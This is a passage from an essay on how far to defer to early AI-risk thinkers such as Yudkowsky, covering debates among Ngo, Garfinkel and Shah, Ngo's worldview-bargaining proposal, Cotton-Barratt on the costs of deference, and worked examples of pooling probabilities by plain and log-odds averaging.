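Richard Ngo, a safety researcher, agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he voted against the post and called its thesis "transparently false". In his view, hardly anyone alive had thought as well as Yudkowsky about such a hard subject, and most people with cleaner records had never made big claims that could have proved wrong. He thought anyone who works in a new field will have a mixed track record.

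Ngo's argument relies on a handful of people coming up with most important new ideas. If they do, ignoring one of them means missing many important ideas, and treating them like any other well-informed person wastes most of what they have to offer. He thinks that now the arguments for AI risk are familiar, it is hard to appreciate how much worse most of us would have been at inventing them, or how many foolish things we would have said along the way.

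He also distinguished between what a person concludes from their own reasoning and what they believe after taking into account that other smart people disagree. Yudkowsky may mostly report the first kind of belief, while more cautious people report the second. The cautious people will then look better calibrated, even if they understand the subject less well. If everyone defers to them, they will be relying on people who are themselves deferring to others, and the few who think for themselves will lose influence.

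So Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give a lot of weight to the corrected outlook. He wanted to weigh the outlook as a whole because its parts depend on one another. For example, someone who adopts only Yudkowsky's belief that AI is by far the greatest danger might move all their money into AI safety. But Yudkowsky also thinks that most existing safety work is useless, so he wouldn't recommend that.

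Garfinkel answered that Ngo had conflated two questions. He agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but didn't think this meant that people should give his probabilities more weight than those of other researchers, including Ngo. By 2022 the movement already took AI risk seriously. Its members needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%, and an original thinker could be badly wrong about that.

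Denrell and Fang's research on forecasters fits both positions. A person who reacts strongly to faint clues will notice more important possibilities than a careful person, but will also overestimate how likely they are. Ngo also argued that the movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over ten years was better evidence than any of Garfinkel's examples. That is doubtful, because Garfinkel complained that people were moving towards Yudkowsky out of deference, and many of them had learned about AI risk from the same few writers.

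### Twofold or ten-thousandfold?

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought Ngo's view suited people whose job is to find new ideas, but a funder deciding whether to move money from preventing pandemics to AI safety has to use some probability. Ngo replied that the exact figure rarely matters. If Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, he would be a terrible forecaster by the usual scoring rules, but a factor of two seldom changes a grant decision when everything else is so uncertain.

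One of Shah's examples in the same thread was work to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that probability, the work matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't end humanity anyway. Shah put the chance of doom below 50%, so he thought the work kept at least half its value, which is at least 5,000 times what it would be worth at 99.99%.

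Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, because the higher figure excluded what Yudkowsky called miracles. At 95%, the gap in this example shrinks to about tenfold, which is still large enough to change where a funder's money should go.

Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply over an odd example of Shah's, an organization that would fix Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more work. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could cut the risk of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, while the rest of the field could cut it by no more than 0.01 points, even with all the money it could use. On those estimates, the organization would be 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Shah thought it was 10 to 100 times less important than that work, so their views would differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

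Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much, and calculated the organization's value in another way. He assumed that it depended mainly on whether Yudkowsky was right about a few ideas behind his research. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks this is 90% likely and Ngo thinks it is 10% likely. Adopting one view instead of the other changes the organization's value by a factor of nine. But Ngo was proposing to treat Yudkowsky as twice as confident as he should be, which cuts the 90% to 45%, and then to give this corrected view 30% of the weight:

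0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

Someone who gave Yudkowsky no special weight would use about 0.1, so the choice between Garfinkel's advice and Ngo's makes only a twofold difference.

Shah called Ngo's method a crazy way to compare charities. Suppose one person is 70% sure that the case for giving children deworming pills is correct, and another is 50% sure. By that method, they should disagree about the value of deworming by a factor of only 1.4. Shah objected that the method leaves out how much good deworming does compared with, say, giving people cash. It would also mean that hardly any project could be more than ten times as good as another, so there would be little point in comparing them.

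Shah and Ngo got such different answers partly because they were describing different readers. Shah's reader adopts Yudkowsky's view outright, while Ngo's reader mixes a toned-down version of it with other views. Mixing makes a large difference in the pandemic example. If you give 30% of the weight to someone who thinks pandemic work keeps 0.01% of its value, and 70% to someone who thinks it keeps half, you conclude that it keeps about 35%. That is less than a third below the value it had on Shah's view.

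Ngo and Shah also let different things vary. In Ngo's calculation, both sides agree on how useful the organization would be if Yudkowsky were right, and disagree only about the chance that he is. A probability can't exceed 100%, so their disagreement has a limit. In Shah's, they also disagree about how much good the organization and the alternatives would do, and those amounts have no such limit.

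Averaging your view with an early thinker's doesn't help much when the early thinker is extremely enthusiastic. Suppose you value a project at 1 and an early thinker values it at 1,000. If you give the early thinker's view 30% of the weight, the average is about 301, almost all of which comes from their estimate. Averaging is safe when the other person thinks most projects are useless, but not when they think one project is almost infinitely important.

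### Combining advice instead of probabilities

Ngo proposed a way around this problem the following month in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). He argues that people should combine other people's advice instead of averaging their beliefs. He uses "worldview" to mean any outlook that produces opinions independently of the others, such as an ideology, a scientific theory or one person's views.

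His example is a student considering applying to MIT. One adviser says the student will probably get in but regret going. Another says the student has almost no chance of getting in but would love it there. Averaging their views on admission and enjoyment separately suggests a fair chance of a fairly good experience. This is more hopeful than either adviser's view, and both would tell the student not to put much effort into applying.

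The same thing can happen with AI risk. Suppose an early mover thinks that catastrophe is 90% likely and that a research program has a 1% chance of preventing it, so the program has a 0.9% chance of saving the world. A skeptic gives 5% and 40%, which makes the chance 2%. Averaging the two answers to each question gives 47.5% and 20.5%, and multiplying these gives almost 10%. The program now looks about five times as good as the skeptic believes and more than ten times as good as the early mover believes. (These figures are invented.)

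Ngo proposes estimating how useful each worldview's advice is, identifying the decisions that matter most according to each one, and then looking for a plan that gives each worldview the most influence over those decisions. He compares this to a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, and more trustworthy worldviews get more votes. If the delegates can't agree on how to spend a budget, they can split it. A delegate with half the money can usually get much more than half of what they want, because they buy the most important things first.

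Large funders already do something similar. Coefficient Giving considers several worldviews plausible, some of which imply that work on global catastrophes does far more good than anything else. It divides its money among causes such as global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks rather than spending it all according to the worldview it finds most likely.

Shah accepted that dividing resources this way was reasonable, but thought it didn't settle Garfinkel's question. Cutting one thinker's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of your resources, so it still matters how much you trust that person. Ngo replied that a change in funding would make little difference in AI alignment, because nobody knew how to spend much more money well.

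The proposal also suits funders better than governments. Nate Soares wants a global ban on advanced AI and Nick Bostrom opposes one, and a government can't adopt both positions. Ngo expects that real decisions usually offer a compromise, and some are possible here, such as slowing down for a few years. But a compromise can lose what made each plan attractive. If Soares is right, for example, building a superintelligence after a short delay would still kill everyone.

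Ngo admits that advice is harder to grade than predictions, because people follow only some of it and never see how the rest would have turned out. He therefore expects to keep using predictions as a rough guide, while giving more credit for being original and broadly right than for exact probabilities. He also admits that no one has solved how to find the ideal bargain among worldviews, and that the delegates would have to understand one another very well to reach it. Someone who understood the worldviews that well might not need to defer to any of them.

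One reader thought the whole approach was a step in the wrong direction. This reader argued that most worldviews include strong claims about only a few things, so they conflict less often than Ngo supposes. Yudkowsky might have no firm opinion about most features of future AI, except that no combination of them makes alignment easy. Shah might believe that some ordinary process solves most problems most of the time. Each belief could fit a great deal of past experience, but at least one must fail when applied to alignment. The way to find out which is to study why each has worked before. Until someone has done that, the reader thought it more accurate to admit that you don't know which is wrong than to force a compromise.

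Ngo replied that some outlooks conflict on every subject. An environmentalist and a free-market economist may know little about each other's fields, but each is confident that they would turn out to be right about the details. He agreed that examining the reasons is better when you can do it, and by the end of the exchange both participants thought they might not disagree much. His proposal is for people who lack the time or knowledge to do that, which includes most people considering deferring to an early mover.

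### What deferring costs

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another writer in the effective altruism movement, examined how deferring affects the person who defers. He separates deferring to people because they know better from deferring because they are in charge. He thinks both are useful, since nobody has time to investigate everything and a large project would fail if everyone followed their own plan. But people confuse the two, for instance when an employee who follows the boss's plan gradually comes to believe the assumptions behind it.

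The obvious danger in deferring to someone is choosing the wrong person. Cotton-Barratt adds that you can choose the right person and still make a worse decision, because you can't tell them enough about your situation or they can't tell you enough about their answer. In the extreme case, you only read an article by someone and imagine what they would advise. Many people who defer to a famous early mover do this. Even if Yudkowsky has good judgment about AI, a student who infers from his essays that there is no point in finishing a degree has not received his advice.

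Deferring also slows down learning. People who act on their own ideas find out when they are wrong, but if they act on someone else's, they may not know which idea failed. They may also forget that they borrowed a belief and keep it after they have learned enough to judge for themselves.

When a whole community defers, people who get a view through a long chain of others have little contact with whoever did the thinking. It becomes hard to tell how many people reached the view independently. Revisions also spread slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their dates for advanced AI both earlier and later, so anyone who heard a date from a friend of a friend may well have held a view that Kokotajlo's group had already dropped.

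Cotton-Barratt is most comfortable with deferring when you are starting to learn an established subject, with agreed ways of measuring progress, and you keep asking why the answer is right. He is less sure about fields without such agreement, and he counts the question of which problems in the world matter most among them. He suggests telling people when you are deferring to them, so that they know how much depends on their opinion. You can also ask for advice without deferring.

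### Putting a weight on someone's probability

Suppose you think that there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, and an early mover you respect thinks that there is a 90% chance. You decide to give the early mover's estimate 20% of the weight and your own 80%. The simplest method is to take a weighted average:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%

You could instead average the logarithms of the odds. Your 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and the early mover's 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Averaging the logarithms with the same weights is equivalent to this:

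(1/19)^0.8 × 9^0.2 ≈ 0.147

Odds of 0.147 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 13%. So two reasonable methods, applied to the same opinions with the same weights, give 22% and 13%.

The plain average makes sense if you think either you or the early mover has the right picture of the world, with a 20% chance that it's the early mover. Averaging log-odds treats each probability as a measure of how strong that person's evidence is. Odds of 1 to 19 are further from even than odds of 9 to 1, so your confidence that there will be no catastrophe has more effect on the result than in the plain average.

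The table shows what happens if the early mover's estimate or its weight changes while your own estimate stays at 5%.

| Early mover's estimate | Weight on it | Plain average | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | 13% | 8% |
| 90% | 20% | 22% | 13% |
| 99.99% | 20% | 24% | 37% |
| 90% | 40% | 39% | 29% |

With a plain average, it hardly matters whether the early mover says 90% or 99.99%, but doubling the early mover's weight raises your estimate from 22% to 39%. This supports both Ngo's claim that an early thinker's exact probability matters less than people suppose and Shah's claim that the weight matters a great deal. If you average log-odds instead, extreme confidence has a large effect. Someone who says 99.99% moves you to 37%, so you would first need to be sure that the person has such strong evidence. The first row shows Ngo's correction for overconfidence, which halves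 the early mover's estimate before you average.

Choosing how much weight to give an early mover's estimate is the hard part. Ideally the weight would depend on how accurate that person's estimates of this kind have been, but nobody has a record of correct predictions about AI catastrophe, and Thomas Larsen would not count a record from another subject. If a second early mover got the 90% estimate from the first, the two should share the weight that the first would get alone.

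### Ideas, forecasts and plans

Ideas are the safest thing to take from an early thinker, because you can examine an idea and discard it if it's bad. Yudkowsky's warning about nanotechnology would have done little harm to someone who treated it as a question for chemists. A thinker is worth reading if they produce some important ideas that others miss, as Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom all have. Ngo is right that a few embarrassing mistakes are no reason to stop reading them.

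Calibration matters much more for using someone's probabilities than for using their ideas. Ajeya Cotra and Kokotajlo have published enough dated forecasts to justify giving real weight to their predictions of what AI will be able to do next year. On catastrophe, an early thinker's opinion is better evidence of which way to move your estimate than of how far to move it. One commenter under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* thought that Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to about AI between about 2004 and 2014 but had always been overconfident, and advised moving towards his probabilities without adopting them. A reader who starts at 5% might reasonably end up at 10% or 20%, but would need to find the arguments themselves convincing to reach 90%.

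Plans need the most checking. Shah gave three kinds of evidence about whether someone's advice will do good two rough scores each, out of ten. One is for how easy the evidence is to judge, and the other is for how closely it correlates with the advice doing good.

| Evidence | Ease of judging | Link with future good |
|---|---|---|
| The person's stated beliefs | 5 | 3 |
| How coherent their outlook is | 3 | 2 |
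| What their past advice would have achieved | 1 | 7 |

These are guesses, and Ngo disagreed with some of them. In the last column, he gave coherence a 5 and well-calibrated probabilities only a 2, because he thinks strong, unified views are common among the people who achieve the most. He also thought past advice was easier to judge than Shah did, since Yudkowsky's main effect had been to get people working on alignment much earlier, which both considered good. But Yudkowsky also helped DeepMind find an early investor, so even his effect so far is hard to assess.

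He has also reversed his advice. In 2000 he wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible to protect the world from nanotechnology, and he now wants governments to stop anyone from building one. He had good reasons to change his mind, but donors who trusted him as a strategist in 2000 would have paid for the kind of project he now wants to ban. Before following an early thinker's plan, it makes sense to identify the assumptions it depends on and check them with people who know about treaties, companies or engineering.
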